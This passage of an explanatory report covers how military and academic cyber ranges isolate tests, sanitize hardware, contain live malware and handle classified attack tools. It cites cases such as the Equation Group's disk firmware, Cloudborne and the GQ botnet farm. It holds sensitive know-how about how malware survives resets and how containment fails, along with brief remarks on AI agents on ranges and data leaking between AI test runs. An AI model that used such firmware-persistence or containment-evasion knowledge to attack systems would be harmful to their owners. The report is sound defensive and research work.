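Virtual machines on one server rely on a hypervisor, the program that divides the server's processor and memory among them. Jin, Keller and Rexford warn in *Virtual Switching Without a Hypervisor for a More Secure Cloud* that one cloud customer can attack another by compromising the hypervisor they share. Their design runs each virtual machine directly on the hardware, with processor and memory reserved in advance, and puts the software that handles network traffic in its own compartment. This leaves less shared software to attack, but one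 virtual machine can't use another's idle memory.

The virtual machines still share physical chips. In 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a set of processor flaws that could let one virtual machine read data belonging to another on the same processor. Tests on separate servers avoid this risk because they don't share a processor.

| | Separate machines joined by a layer-1 switch | Virtual networks on a shared switch | Virtual machines on a shared server |
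|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a change | Connecting takes a moment, but preparing a physical server can take hours | Seconds, if the machine is ready | Seconds or minutes, including the new machine |
| Cost | High, because each test needs its own servers and switch ports | Low, because tests share switches and cables | Lowest per machine, because many share one server |
| What an attacker must break | The range control system or the layer-1 switch | The shared switch's software or settings | The hypervisor or the processor's own protections |

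The cost of virtual separation depends partly on how finely a range divides its users. *The Cyber Range Lite* (Martucci, Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) describes a university teaching range whose virtual machines ran in Google's cloud for €150 a month per "world", or copy of the practice network. Students shared the worlds, which staff restored every 12 to 24 hours. Students also shared answers, left files that others could find, and experienced delays and crashes. Their work could interfere without a hypervisor breach because they were all inside the same boundary.

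The replacement range used software containers, which need fewer computing resources than virtual machines because they share the host computer's operating system. This made finer separation practical, and in early 2025 the range gave each of 42 students a separate lab. However, a serious flaw in the shared operating system could expose every lab on that computer. That risk seems acceptable for coursework but not for military malware that nobody has fully analysed.

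A range can combine the two approaches by separating tests physically and using virtual machines within each test. The Johns Hopkins design would allow this, because it assigned whole physical machines to enclaves. Malware that broke out of a virtual machine would then control the server, but everything else on that server would belong to the same test. The malware would still have to get past the layer-1 switch to reach another test. This arrangement wastes hardware, since a test with only ten small virtual machines would occupy a whole server.

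The Orlando range, which mixes virtual and physical machines, may work similarly, but no public account shows that two events there never share a server.

Physically separating the servers also achieves little if the tests share other systems. The Orlando upgrade in 2017 expanded a storage area network, which lets many servers use the same disks. If several events keep their data there, the storage software has to separate them, however well the control system manages the switch. A software package repository shared by several enclaves creates a similar connection between tests, and shared services of this kind linked AI test runs in 2026. Giving each enclave its own copy removes that connection, but staff then have to update up to eight copies instead of one.

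## How is a range cleaned between events?

Separate servers isolate two tests from each other only while both are running. After a test ends, the next customer may receive a server that ran malware a few days earlier.

### From the pool and back

Christensen described each event on the National Cyber Range as a six-step cycle. The customer and the range's staff specify what the event needs. Software then reserves, wires and configures machines from a shared pool. The event team runs the test and collects the data, after which a sanitization tool cleans the hardware and returns it to the pool.

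Customers can choose how much of the work to do themselves. Even when they do nearly everything, the range's staff deliver the verified test network and help with sanitization at the end. This makes sense because poor cleaning harms the next customer rather than the one leaving.

Christensen's claim that equipment can be reused after exposure to even the most malicious unknown code depends on the last step. According to the archived official page *National Cyber Range*, this step leaves "no trace" of the test network or its data. The promise covers only equipment the range supplies, and customers who bring their own devices have to take them home afterwards. DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, advises using a real asset such as a parked aircraft only with extreme caution, and only if its owners can reset it to a known trusted state.

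Little public evidence supports the claim. The Defense Intelligence Agency's accreditation shows that an official accepted the risk, but the supporting tests are not public. No public account lists the components that the sanitization tool cleans or explains whether it rewrites firmware. There are also no public reports of an infection passing from one event to another, but this is weak evidence that none has, since such an infection would probably be classified and a stealthy one might go undetected.

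Staff can't search for malware that nobody knows how to recognize, so the cleaning has to work without finding it. For each component, they must either replace its contents or show that the code could not have reached it.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The main civilian standard for erasing equipment is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), also called SP 800-88 Revision 2. In a public draft two months before the final version, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) defined sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". They described three methods:

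- **Clear** overwrites every storage location that a user can address, or resets the device to its factory state. It protects against someone who tries to recover data through the device's ordinary interface.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection as purging and leaves the device unable to store data.

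The final version keeps all three, according to *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, since updated), a guide from the erasure-software company Jetico. For device-specific techniques, NIST now refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications, or a standard their organization has approved.

The difference between clearing and purging is especially important for solid-state drives, which keep spare capacity to replace worn-out memory cells. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900. Overwriting all 900 may leave old data in the other 124, and repeating the process doesn't help. Purging uses commands built into the drive that cover the spare cells too, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented those commands properly.

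Cryptographic erase is the fastest way to purge a drive. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything a user stores on it, so destroying the key takes a fraction of a second and makes the data unreadable. The method fails if somebody stored secrets before turning the encryption on, or if a backup still holds a copy of the key.

Verification then checks whether the technique finished as planned, usually from the tool's completion status and any errors. Validation checks whether the result was good enough for the data. A degausser, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, can run without errors on a solid-state drive and leave the data intact, because flash memory isn't magnetic. The draft does not require anyone to read samples from the drive afterwards unless the organization's own rules call for it.

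NIST's guidelines do not bind national security systems unless the responsible officials adopt them. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) applies to the agency's own staff and contractors and covers equipment classified up to Top Secret that is bound for disposal or recycling. Nearly all its methods are destructive. Staff must disintegrate a magnetic hard disk, burn it above 670°C, or degauss it and then bend its platters. They must disintegrate a solid-state drive or burn it above 500°C. Burning is the only approved method for one newer type of hard disk, which uses heat to record data more densely. The main exception is memory that loses its contents without power, which staff can sanitize by removing all power, including backup batteries, for an hour.

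Under the manual's definition, a sanitized device no longer works. The National Cyber Range therefore cannot rely on this manual to keep its promise of reuse, at least for its drives. Public accounts do not show whether the range erases drives under different rules while they stay in the building, or replaces them and reuses only the rest of the server.

### Why erasing data does not remove all malware

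The NIST and NSA rules are meant to stop people from reading data previously stored on a device. Malware left on a device can do harm even if nobody reads it, because the next owner's machine may run it.

Purging a disk removes everything stored in its ordinary data area, including any malware, but erase commands leave the drive's firmware in place because the drive needs it to work. This firmware runs on a small processor inside the drive and controls where data goes. A drive can therefore meet the standard for purging while its firmware still contains malicious code.

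Staff usually check whether the drive reported a successful erasure, but that report comes from the drive's own firmware. A drive with altered firmware could skip the erasure and still report success. Cryptographic erase works by destroying the drive's encryption key, so it does not remove programs stored in unencrypted areas. Self-encrypting drives may have such areas, including space for programs that run before the operating system starts.

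Organizations that handle malware need additional rules. A storage media policy from NSA (2019), since replaced, required staff to scan removable media under a separate policy on malware incidents. Scanning is less useful on a range because scanners look for code or behaviour they can recognize, and uncharacterized malware may show neither. An ordinary scan also does not examine the firmware inside a drive.

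Destroying a device in a furnace removes both the secrets and the malware on it, but it does not clean other components that the malware may have already reached.

### Malware that survived a reset

In February 2015, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that a sophisticated attack group, which it called the Equation Group, had tools for rewriting the firmware of hard disks from more than a dozen brands. Many researchers link the group to the NSA. The altered firmware survived formatting of the disk and reinstallation of the operating system, and it could keep a hidden storage area for the attackers. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, pointed out that most disks had commands for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so a defender could hardly detect the change. Kaspersky found the tool on very few victims' machines, but it was the kind of state-built weapon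 that a military range might have to test.

Motherboard firmware starts the computer before the operating system loads. In 2018, ESET reported on LoJax, the first malware found in real attacks to hide in UEFI, the modern form of this firmware. ESET attributed it to the group known as Sednit or Fancy Bear. LoJax was stored in a chip on the motherboard, so replacing the hard disk did not remove it. ESET advised victims to rewrite the chip with clean firmware or, if that was impossible, replace the motherboard.

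Those cases involved computers that had stayed with one owner. In 2019, Eclypsium, a firmware-security company, published a test of what happens when a server passes from one customer to another, which is closer to a range's situation. Its researchers rented a physical server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud service, where each customer has a whole machine until they return it. They chose a data centre with few machines of that type so they would have a good chance of getting the same one again.

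The researchers recorded the server's serial numbers and then changed its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart, monitor and reinstall the server remotely. They changed one bit in a comment in the controller's firmware, which did not affect how it worked, and added an administrator account. They then returned the server, rented more machines under a different account, and recognized the original by its serial numbers.

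IBM's reset had removed the extra administrator account but left the altered bit, the old logs and the main password on the controller. Someone who checked only the list of accounts would have concluded that the reset had worked. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne.

Eclypsium's test showed that IBM's process did not rewrite this firmware between customers, so a malicious change in the same place could also have survived. Any customer could make such a change without breaking into anything. The test involved one server and a harmless change, so it does not show how common the problem was or whether anyone had exploited it.

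Eclypsium first told IBM about the problem in September 2018. In February 2019, IBM announced that it would rewrite the firmware of every management controller before reuse, including those that reported an up-to-date version. IBM rated the problem's severity as low, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10 because a management controller has more power over a server than the server's own operating system. Tech Monitor reported that Eclypsium still had unauthorized access on the morning of publication.

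Rewriting firmware also requires care. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, points out that a controller reports its own version, so staff who rely on that report are trusting the component they are trying to check. The iLOBleed malware, which researchers described in 2021, exploited this by simulating upgrades that administrators attempted and staying on the infected controller.

### What to clean, and how to check it

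A thorough firmware check bypasses the device's own reports. Staff can connect an external programmer, a tool that reads and writes a memory chip directly, and compare the chip's contents with a known good copy.

| Place | What removes leftover code or data | How staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | An hour without mains power or backup batteries | Confirm with the manufacturer which chips lose their contents, and record the time |
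| Disk contents | Purging or destruction | Look for errors in the tool's report, or inspect the fragments |
| Disk firmware | Rewriting, if the manufacturer supports it, or destruction | Often no reliable check, because many drives do not let owners read the firmware |
| Motherboard firmware | Rewriting the chip with an external programmer | Read the chip again and compare it with a trusted copy |
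| Management controller | Rewriting the firmware, deleting accounts and logs, and changing passwords | Read the chip directly, without relying on the version it reports |
| Network switch | Resetting the settings and reinstalling the firmware | Compare the settings and firmware with trusted copies |
| Shared storage | Destroying the encryption key for that event's data | Confirm that all the data was encrypted from the start and no copy of the key remains |

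Staff may not know what memory a device contains. Chandramouli and Hibbard, like NSA, suggest asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which identifies memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Some newer kinds of working memory keep their contents without power, so unplugging the machine does not clean them.

Network switches are hard to sanitize. According to guidance from UTHSC, a health sciences university in Tennessee, most routers and switches offer a way to clear their contents but not to purge them. A factory reset may only remove the pointers to old files, and it usually leaves the firmware unchanged. If a switch has carried Top Secret traffic, an official may require that it be destroyed before it leaves the building.

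Staff cannot destroy shared storage while other events are using it. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that erasing only part of a drive is hard to verify, since the drive may have moved some data out of a faulty area. If each event's data is encrypted with its own key from the beginning, staff can make that data unreadable by destroying the key, without affecting other events. Any files that remain readable could carry malware into the next event or give a later AI agent information from an earlier run.

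The master copies that staff use to rebuild machines need the most protection. If malware alters the master copy of an operating system, every rebuild from it will reinstall the malware. Test machines should be able to read the master copies but not change them, and staff should check each copy's hash before using it.

### A server after a Top Secret test

Suppose a server with two solid-state drives has spent two weeks in a Top Secret malware test, and the range wants to use it next in a Secret event. The National Cyber Range has not published its procedure for reusing equipment this way, but a careful procedure might go as follows.

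Cleaning starts before the malware is loaded, when staff copy the firmware from the server's motherboard and management controller and store the copies where the server cannot reach them. They may need the copies later because manufacturers do not always publish the exact version installed on a machine.

When the test ends, staff save the data the customer wants to keep. They disconnect the server from the network and then unplug it, because the management controller keeps running on standby power when the server is off. They also remove any backup batteries and wait an hour to clear the main memory.

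Staff next remove the drives and have them disintegrated. Purging the drives would probably remove the secrets and any malware among the files, but nobody has fully analysed this malware, and staff have no dependable way to check the drives' firmware for it. New drives also cost much less than a new server.

Staff then read the motherboard's firmware chip. Its contents match the earlier copy except in the area that holds settings, which change in normal use. Staff still rewrite the entire chip, including the settings, and read it again to confirm that the rewrite worked.

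If the management controller's firmware matches too, staff rewrite it, delete the controller's accounts and logs, and set new passwords. They replace the network card, whose firmware they cannot easily read. They then start the server with its new drives on an isolated network and watch for unexpected traffic. Malware can stay dormant, so this test can't replace the earlier checks. Finally, a second person reviews the record and approves the server's return to the pool.

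If the controller reports the right version number but its firmware has been altered, the server does not go back to the pool. The altered controller could have tampered with other components, so rewriting its firmware would not be enough. The range can destroy the server or reserve it for later tests of the same malware at the same classification level. Staff preserve a copy of the altered firmware for the customer, who will want to know that the malware can do this. They also have to examine every other server from the event.

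Even if every check succeeds, someone still has to decide how to handle any classified data left on the server. The controller's flash memory may have held logs from the Top Secret test, and NSA's manual gives only destructive methods for flash memory. An official might accept rewriting the memory if the server stays inside the same secure building. If the range later throws the server away, staff who follow the manual will have to remove the flash chips and destroy them.

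Doing all this by hand is practical for a few servers but not for hundreds. Some servers have a security chip that records hashes of firmware as the machine starts. Another computer can check a whole pool automatically by comparing these hashes with an approved list. However, this covers only the components that the chip measures, which often don't include the firmware inside disks.

### Snapshots and rebuilds

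Virtual machines are much easier to clean. A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, at a particular moment. When staff restore it, the hypervisor discards every change made since then, including any that nobody detected. A virtual machine's motherboard firmware is also software, and its settings are usually stored in a file on the server, so a complete snapshot can restore them too.

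Staff have to restore all the machines in a test together. If ten virtual machines have a worm and staff restore them one at a time while the others are still running, the worm can infect each one again as soon as it restarts. It is safer to stop all ten, restore them all, and only then reconnect them.

A snapshot also cannot undo changes outside the virtual machine. Eclypsium warned that malware that escapes a virtual machine could attack the physical server's firmware and spread to other customers on the same hardware. Escaping is harder than changing the firmware of a rented physical server, but testers can't rule it out when they don't know what the malware can do. Giving a virtual machine direct control of a physical device, such as a network card, further weakens its isolation from the server.

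Restoring a snapshot does not remove old secrets from the underlying disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that cryptographic erase may be the only workable way to purge virtual storage when its users have no direct access to the physical drives.

| | Restoring a snapshot | Rebuilding a physical server |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds or minutes | Under an hour for a simple reinstallation, or days with firmware checks and new parts |
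| What it resets | The virtual machine's disk, and its memory and firmware settings if the snapshot includes them | The disk contents, plus any firmware that staff rewrite |
| What it can miss | Malware that has escaped to the server, and old data on the underlying disks | Altered firmware in a component that nobody checked |
| Where it fits | Repeated runs within one event | A change of customer, or a suspected escape from a virtual machine |

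A range can use both methods by restoring snapshots between runs and fully cleaning the physical servers when the event ends. Anything a snapshot restore misses may spoil the customer's results, but it does not expose another customer.

Some malware stays inactive if it detects a virtual machine, so testers have to run it on physical hardware and rebuild the machine for each repetition. A server that Eclypsium rented took about 45 minutes to prepare. At that rate, 100 repetitions would take 75 hours of preparation per machine, not including firmware checks.

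## When may an experiment touch the real internet?

A clean machine is of little use if the malware does nothing when it runs. On an isolated network, much malware cannot reach its controller, the server its operators use to send it instructions, so researchers may record little more than repeated attempts to connect.

In *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, Deng, Shi and Mirkovic (2017) ran 2,994 malware samples for five minutes at a time, both in full isolation and with limited internet access. Of these, 1,737 produced some network traffic, and 78 percent of that group opened more connections with limited access than in isolation. They concluded that those samples become dormant in isolation, but their measurement doesn't show that, because a sample that opened four connections in isolation and five with access would count towards the 78 percent. The result does suggest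 that a fully isolated test of captured malware often misses some of its network activity.

Internet access doesn't guarantee realism either. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues ran 10,670 malware samples with internet access, and only 4,235 showed any network activity. Security organizations had also taken over some of the criminals' control servers. In 59 of 394 runs of the Sality family, the malware contacted an address that defenders controlled.

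Whether an experiment needs outside access depends largely on who wrote the malware. Testers who wrote an attack tool can run its controller inside the test enclave, so a military range that tests its own tools can usually stay isolated from the internet. Researchers who study other people's malware, like those at Valcartier who wanted an unfiltered connection, often have no copy of the controller and may need to reach it over the internet.

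### Two sets of limits

The DETER testbed, built with US government funding, hosted an early attempt to allow such connections safely. In 2008 it had about 370 computers at the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley. That year, Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues argued in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management* that complete containment makes experiments hard to observe and control, and that it is also hard to achieve because of forgotten paths, equipment failures and design mistakes.

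Their alternative divides the work between the experimenter and the testbed. The testbed's operators have to block everything if they know nothing about an experiment, but they can block less if they know it will stay within certain limits. Wroclawski and colleagues write the combination as *C* = *T*₂(*T*₁()), where *T*₁ stands for the limits on what the experiment does and *T*₂ for the limits that the testbed then places on it. The combination has to be safe, but neither set of limits has to be sufficient alone.

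Suppose researchers studying a worm alter it to shut itself down unless it receives a signal, called a heartbeat, every 30 seconds. A machine inside the testbed sends the heartbeat, and the testbed prevents the heartbeat from leaving, so any copy of the worm that escapes will shut down.

If a fast worm doubled its number of copies every three seconds, one escaped copy would become about a thousand in 30 seconds. The outbreak might continue after that, because each newly infected machine could start its own 30-second countdown and infect others before it ran out. Wroclawski and colleagues therefore also limit the worm to one message after each heartbeat. A copy inside the testbed could still infect a machine outside, but the new copy would receive no heartbeat, send nothing and shut down.

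One generation can still include many machines. With 100 infected machines inside the range and a heartbeat every 30 seconds, the worm could send 12,000 messages in an hour. In the worst case, each message would infect a stranger's computer for up to half a minute. Most operators would presumably want a limit on destinations as well.

The limits also affect what the experiment can measure. Slowing the worm may be acceptable if the researchers want to know how it chooses targets, but it ruins a measurement of how fast the worm spreads. For a speed test, they could confine the worm to a small range of addresses that the public internet does not route. It could then run at full speed, but they would learn little about how it chooses targets on a larger network. Under this method, researchers have to state each limit, which lets them check whether it invalidates their result.

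### Reasons to trust a limit

The heartbeat protects nobody if the worm ignores it. Wroclawski and colleagues list four grounds for accepting that an experiment will stay within its limits:

- Belief rests on the experimenter's understanding of the code or on how it behaved before. They consider this very weak, and acceptable alone only when the risk is very low.
- Correctness by construction means that a tool generated the code with the limit built in. They were adapting Metasploit, a toolkit for building exploits, to do this.
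- Verification means that somebody else has inspected the code, by hand or with analysis software.
- Enforcement means that something outside the code imposes the limit, for example by controlling the requests it makes to the operating system.

The plan for DETER treated every experiment as risky until proven otherwise and accepted only limits that the testbed could audit. Software would monitor these limits throughout the experiment and respond to violations with anything from sending an email to ending the experiment immediately. Outside traffic would pass through dedicated machines that filtered, inspected and recorded it. If one of the testbed's own limits failed, the whole testbed would stop.

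By 2017, the testbed had a function called "risky experiment management", which Deng and colleagues used for their study. They set it to allow all web traffic and internet address lookups, and a gateway inside their experiment applied finer rules. Much of the protection therefore depended on researchers who had an interest in getting results. If their gateway had failed, the testbed's rule would have let the malware reach any website.

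### GQ: blocking first, then deciding flow by flow

*GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that assumes much less about the malware. The system, also called GQ, was an academic "farm" of deliberately infected machines. Its developers had run it for six years, mainly to study botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control.

Each infected machine in GQ had its own virtual network, and all traffic to and from the machines passed through a central gateway. When a machine opened a new flow, an exchange between two network addresses, the gateway asked a separate computer called the containment server what to do. The server could choose from six actions:

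| Action | What happens to the flow |
|---|---|
| Forward | It continues to its destination unchanged |
| Rate-limit | It continues, but at a restricted speed |
| Drop | The gateway blocks it |
| Redirect | It goes to a different destination |
| Reflect | It goes to a stand-in server inside the farm |
| Rewrite | The containment server changes its contents on the way |

Rewriting lets researchers alter the traffic on a connection without ending it. In an example from Kreibich and colleagues, an infected machine requests a program from a server. The containment server requests a different file instead and replies to the machine that the program does not exist.

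A new sample started with no outside access. GQ sent all the sample's traffic to a "sink" server, which accepted everything without giving meaningful replies. The researchers studied this traffic, tried to identify the requests for instructions, and wrote the narrowest rules they could to allow only those. For example, they might allow web requests whose addresses followed a particular pattern, but not web traffic in general. They then reran the sample and repeated the process until it could reach its controller and do nothing else outside. A separate filter limited the rate of connections in case the rules were wrong.

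An activity report from the farm shows how little traffic had to leave. A machine infected with Grum, which sends spam, made 682 connections to its controller and nearly 145,000 attempts to deliver mail. GQ forwarded the controller connections and reflected the delivery attempts to an imitation mail server, so the researchers could collect the spam without sending it to anyone.

GQ began as a trap for worms and caught 66 distinct ones in early 2006. Some took several minutes to infect the next machine in the farm, so a short test would have missed their spread. Kreibich and colleagues later used GQ to study the Storm, MegaD and Waledac botnets and malware that generates fraudulent clicks on advertisements. They also classified about 10,000 samples by their initial traffic.

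### What GQ's developers got wrong

In 2008, the team thought it understood Storm well, and the right rules seemed obvious. Its machines relayed traffic between Storm's operators and other infected computers, and published accounts often stated that such relays did not attack anyone. In June, unexpected file-transfer connections began to arrive at the sink server. An operator was trying to use the relays to log in to other people's websites and insert malicious code into their pages. The attacks failed because GQ forwarded only Storm's known control traffic. They would have gone through if the team had relied on the published accounts and used looser rules.

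Another mistake did reach the outside world. In 2009, machines infected with Waledac stopped working because the imitation mail server did not send the greeting that Google's server would. The team allowed a single, apparently harmless test message to go to Google. Waledac's own greeting contained a distinctive phrase. Google recognized it and reported it to blacklist maintainers, and GQ's addresses appeared on a blacklist. The team stopped allowing such messages. It later wrote a program that fetched greetings from real mail servers and repeated them to the malware, so that this program, rather than the malware, made the outside contact.

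Family labels were also unreliable. One sample behaved sometimes like MegaD and sometimes like Grum, so it is risky to choose rules by a sample's supposed family. Kreibich and colleagues acknowledge that they could not automatically verify that a set of rules worked as intended. They also assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine, and a range testing uncharacterized code should not rely on that assumption.

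The team behind Botlab, another botnet project, had already stopped running new samples. They concluded that even a harmless-looking message to a controller could cause other infected machines to send harmful traffic. Kreibich and colleagues were more optimistic. They reported that most samples still had recognizable control traffic, and argued that tight rules could prevent harm even when those rules stopped the malware from working. This does not fully answer Botlab's objection, because GQ could control only what its own machines sent, not what a criminal's server did after hearing from them.

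### How often researchers contained their malware

Rossow and colleagues, who included two of GQ's developers, proposed minimum rules for such experiments. Researchers should redirect spam and attempted infections to local servers, and detect and stop denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. They should also describe these measures and how they might have affected the results. Ideally, they should monitor and discuss any breaches. Rossow and colleagues considered containment essential, but also recommended that researchers normally provide internet access for realism.

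The team then reviewed 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware. Three quarters had allowed the malware internet access. Containment was relevant to 28 papers, of which only 21 percent met the standard. Another 71 percent did not mention containment, and two papers said they had deliberately used none. Papers from the most prestigious conferences did only slightly better, with 27 percent meeting the standard.

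The 71 percent may include careful researchers who left out the details. The reviewers looked for those details in technical reports, but found that few described the rules in use. The survey is also 14 years old and covers published academic work, not practice on military ranges. Still, readers of most of those papers could not tell whether the experiment had harmed anyone.

Following the rules can spoil an experiment. Rossow and colleagues saw spam-sending malware stop when they redirected its mail to a local server that accepted everything. GQ's team had already had the same problem and gradually made its imitation mail server more realistic, but each improvement takes work and gives criminals a reason to look for another difference from a real one.

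### STARDUST: watching live attackers

Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) went further and gave human attackers a network to explore. In NICT's *A State-of-the-Art R&D on Cybersecurity* (2018), the director of its cybersecurity laboratory explains that analysing malware alone gives an incomplete picture of the person behind the attack. NICT's STARDUST system imitates an organization's network, with office computers, servers, documents and email. Analysts infect one computer and wait for somebody to take control of it.

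By default, GQ blocked any outgoing traffic its operators did not understand. STARDUST's rules were almost the reverse. Its decoy machines could connect to attackers' servers without any particular restriction, and its gateway blocked only traffic it recognized as denial-of-service attacks or spreading infections (Tsuda, Tomine and colleagues, 2017).

STARDUST can also route its traffic through a real organization's network so that the attacker sees a convincing address. The design forbids the decoys from connecting to that organization's own computers. As with the tunnels between military ranges, this protection depends on the gateways' settings, and a mistake could give a live attacker access to those computers.

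Realism clearly helped researchers observe attackers. In a 2015 trial without any documents or email, the attacker looked around, then tried to erase the disk and shut down the computer. Tsuda and colleagues suspected the attacker had recognized the trap. After they added fake files and messages, they observed one case for 43 days.

An observer may have to wait more than an hour for malware to act. In *Executing RATs in a Long-Term Observable Customized Online Sandbox*, Hiruta, Umemura and colleagues (2025) ran 41 samples of malware that lets an attacker operate a computer remotely. Fourteen reached their controllers, and in ten of those cases the researchers saw further activity, such as password theft. This activity began after one minute in one case and after more than an hour in the other nine. A five-minute test like that of Deng and colleagues would have missed all nine, even with a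 perfect connection.

In one case, the attacker used credentials stolen from the decoy to log in to a Google account and connect an email program to it. A filter that checks for floods and spreading infections would not stop this, because the activity looks like ordinary use. An attacker with a working email account can send fraudulent messages to real people, a few at a time.

NICT has since expanded the system. In *STARDUST* (2024), Kanaya, Suzuki and colleagues describe a new version that entered service in October 2023, and write that NICT has lent STARDUST to research partners, including government agencies. Before analysts receive a decoy network, automated tests check, among other things, that it cannot reach other decoy networks running at the same time, but keeping attacks from reaching the real internet still depends on recognizing them in progress.

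### Can an experimenter know what the code will do?

The two-constraint method works best for code that the experimenter wrote or altered. Researchers who add a heartbeat check to a worm can inspect the check and test it in isolation first. Captured malware is much less predictable, and running Storm in GQ showed that even specialists who have studied a malware family closely can be wrong about it.

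Part of the difficulty is that the code can change during the test. In the experiments by Hiruta and colleagues, attackers used the original malware to install other programs, including a password stealer and additional remote-control tools. An inspection before the test would have covered only the first program. Human attackers and AI agents with internet access can also choose each step after seeing the result of the last.

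Monitoring can catch some of what prediction misses, but it may catch it too late. Deng and colleagues note that the purpose of a flow is usually unknown when it begins. The first packet sent to a web server could be a check that the internet works, a request for instructions, or the start of an attack. Their system made an initial decision and revised it as more evidence arrived. That is reasonable for spam or scanning, which do little harm in small amounts, but they acknowledge that a single exploit flow can be destructive.

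Deng and colleagues nevertheless allowed all web traffic out, and stopped a sample only if too many of its connections received no reply. Kreibich and colleagues had warned against opening web access so broadly, because malware can use it for attacks as well as instructions. An attack on a working website receives a reply, so it would not have counted towards the limit. Deng and colleagues received no complaints in twelve weeks, and their address appeared on none of the 203 blacklists they checked. This is fairly good evidence that they did not send much spam or scan many networks. It is weaker evidence that they never attacked a website, since the owner might not have noticed. Their claim to guarantee safety is therefore too strong.

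Inspecting the traffic more closely would help, but encryption often prevents it. Of the 14 samples that reached their controllers in the 2025 experiments, nine used encrypted connections. A gateway that cannot decrypt a connection can still restrict its destination, speed and volume, but it cannot distinguish a request for instructions from stolen data.

Limits are most dependable when they hold regardless of what the code tries to do. A rule that permits one known destination and blocks the rest works even if researchers predict the malware's behaviour wrongly. If they have misunderstood the sample, they will probably lose data, but outsiders are less likely to be harmed. This approach takes labour, because people have to study the traffic and write the rules. In *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, Alwabel, Shi and colleagues proposed automating containment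 so that even novices could run live malware safely. The mistakes GQ's experts made suggest that this would be difficult for unfamiliar samples.

An experiment can reasonably touch the internet when researchers cannot answer their question with an imitation of it, all traffic is blocked by default, and a wrongly permitted connection would do only minor harm. A spam-sending program that needs instructions from one server can meet those conditions. Secret code does not, because even one packet may reveal something about it to outsiders. Worms are also poor candidates, since a single mistake can infect a machine the researchers cannot clean. Worm experiments seldom need the internet, either. GQ's researchers could watch worms spread by giving them other machines in the farm to infect.

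## How are weapons-grade tools handled?

Keeping a secret attack tool off the internet stops outsiders from seeing its traffic, but people still have to store the tool, carry it to the range and account for every copy afterwards. Thieves have taken such tools from the CIA and the NSA.

### How a state's tools differ from captured malware

Analysts capture criminal malware after someone has used it, so its victims and several security companies may already hold copies. But a state's own tool may exist in only a few places. It often relies on a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. If the maker discovers the flaw and releases a patch, the tool stops working on every computer that installs the patch.

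Even without a leak, these tools soon stop being useful. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in a 2019 interview that a guided bomb might stay useful for five, 10 or 15 years, while cyber tools "rarely last six months". *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* (C4ISRNET, 2021) quotes the interview and explains that an adversary may at any moment fix the flaw a tool exploits. An event on the National Cyber Range that lasts three or four weeks from set-up to analysis would take more than a tenth of those six months.

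Secrecy probably makes good testing harder too. The Pentagon's operational testers found in their report on fiscal year 2020 that tests of offensive tools were not routine or rigorous enough to give commanders confidence in those tools. The testers observed or assessed seven offensive events that year, according to C4ISRNET, and wanted better access to experts and to intelligence about targets.

Organizers of training exercises also want operators to use their full range of techniques. This adds the problem Christensen raised, that some weapons are classified at a higher level than the rest of the exercise.

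### Using a secret weapon in a less secret exercise

If an exercise is classified Secret and the weapon is Top Secret, the simplest solution is to run the weapon in a separate Top Secret enclave, which the National Cyber Range can host alongside the Secret one. Operators with the right clearance can then use the real weapon against a realistic target. Trainees on the Secret side never see it, but they also learn nothing from it unless some information about the attack reaches them.

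Operators can pass on the weapon's effects without the weapon itself, as in Ferguson's scenario. Referees often do this by hand, with "white cards" that describe the damage. *Novel Architecture for Naval Cyber-Kinetic Training* (Hasan, Crane and RiCharde, 2025) calls this method cumbersome and error-prone, and describes a prototype that automates it for the US Navy. Software sensors on the range look for changes such as a failed service or a sudden rise in network traffic. They translate each change into a standard effect and send it to the simulation that commanders are using. If the range and the simulation have different classifications, a guard can restrict what passes between them.

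Hasan and colleagues found that several kinds of attack can produce the same effect. This should help keep the weapon secret, because an officer who sees a workstation lose its connection can't tell which attack caused it. The protection is weaker if the effect appears only on machines running one version of one program, since a careful observer could guess where the flaw is.

Organizers can also use a substitute for the weapon. *Network Effects Emulation System* (Merritt, 2019) describes US Navy software that imitates the effects of an attack on chosen workstations, from mild disruption to complete failure, without degrading the network. If a workstation loses contact with the control station, the effects time out and the workstation returns to normal. The heartbeat for worms on the DETER testbed worked on the same principle.

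A more realistic substitute uses real attacks that are already public. Braje's *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* describes a system at MIT Lincoln Laboratory that automatically launches coordinated attacks using many of the exploits in Metasploit. Defenders face working exploits, and a trainee who copies one takes nothing secret.

Neither substitute can show whether the secret weapon works, or whether defenders would notice an attack they had never seen. Offensive teams also need practice with the tools they will use. In August 2024, U.S. Cyber Command included offensive operations in its Cyber Flag exercise for the first time, partly to certify such teams (U.S. Cyber Command, 2024). In July 2026, more than 600 people from over 20 nations used "real-world" offensive and defensive tools on a simulated internet, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise*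 (2026). The command did not say which tools were used or who kept copies, and the tools may have been commercial or public.

### The reported Stuxnet tests

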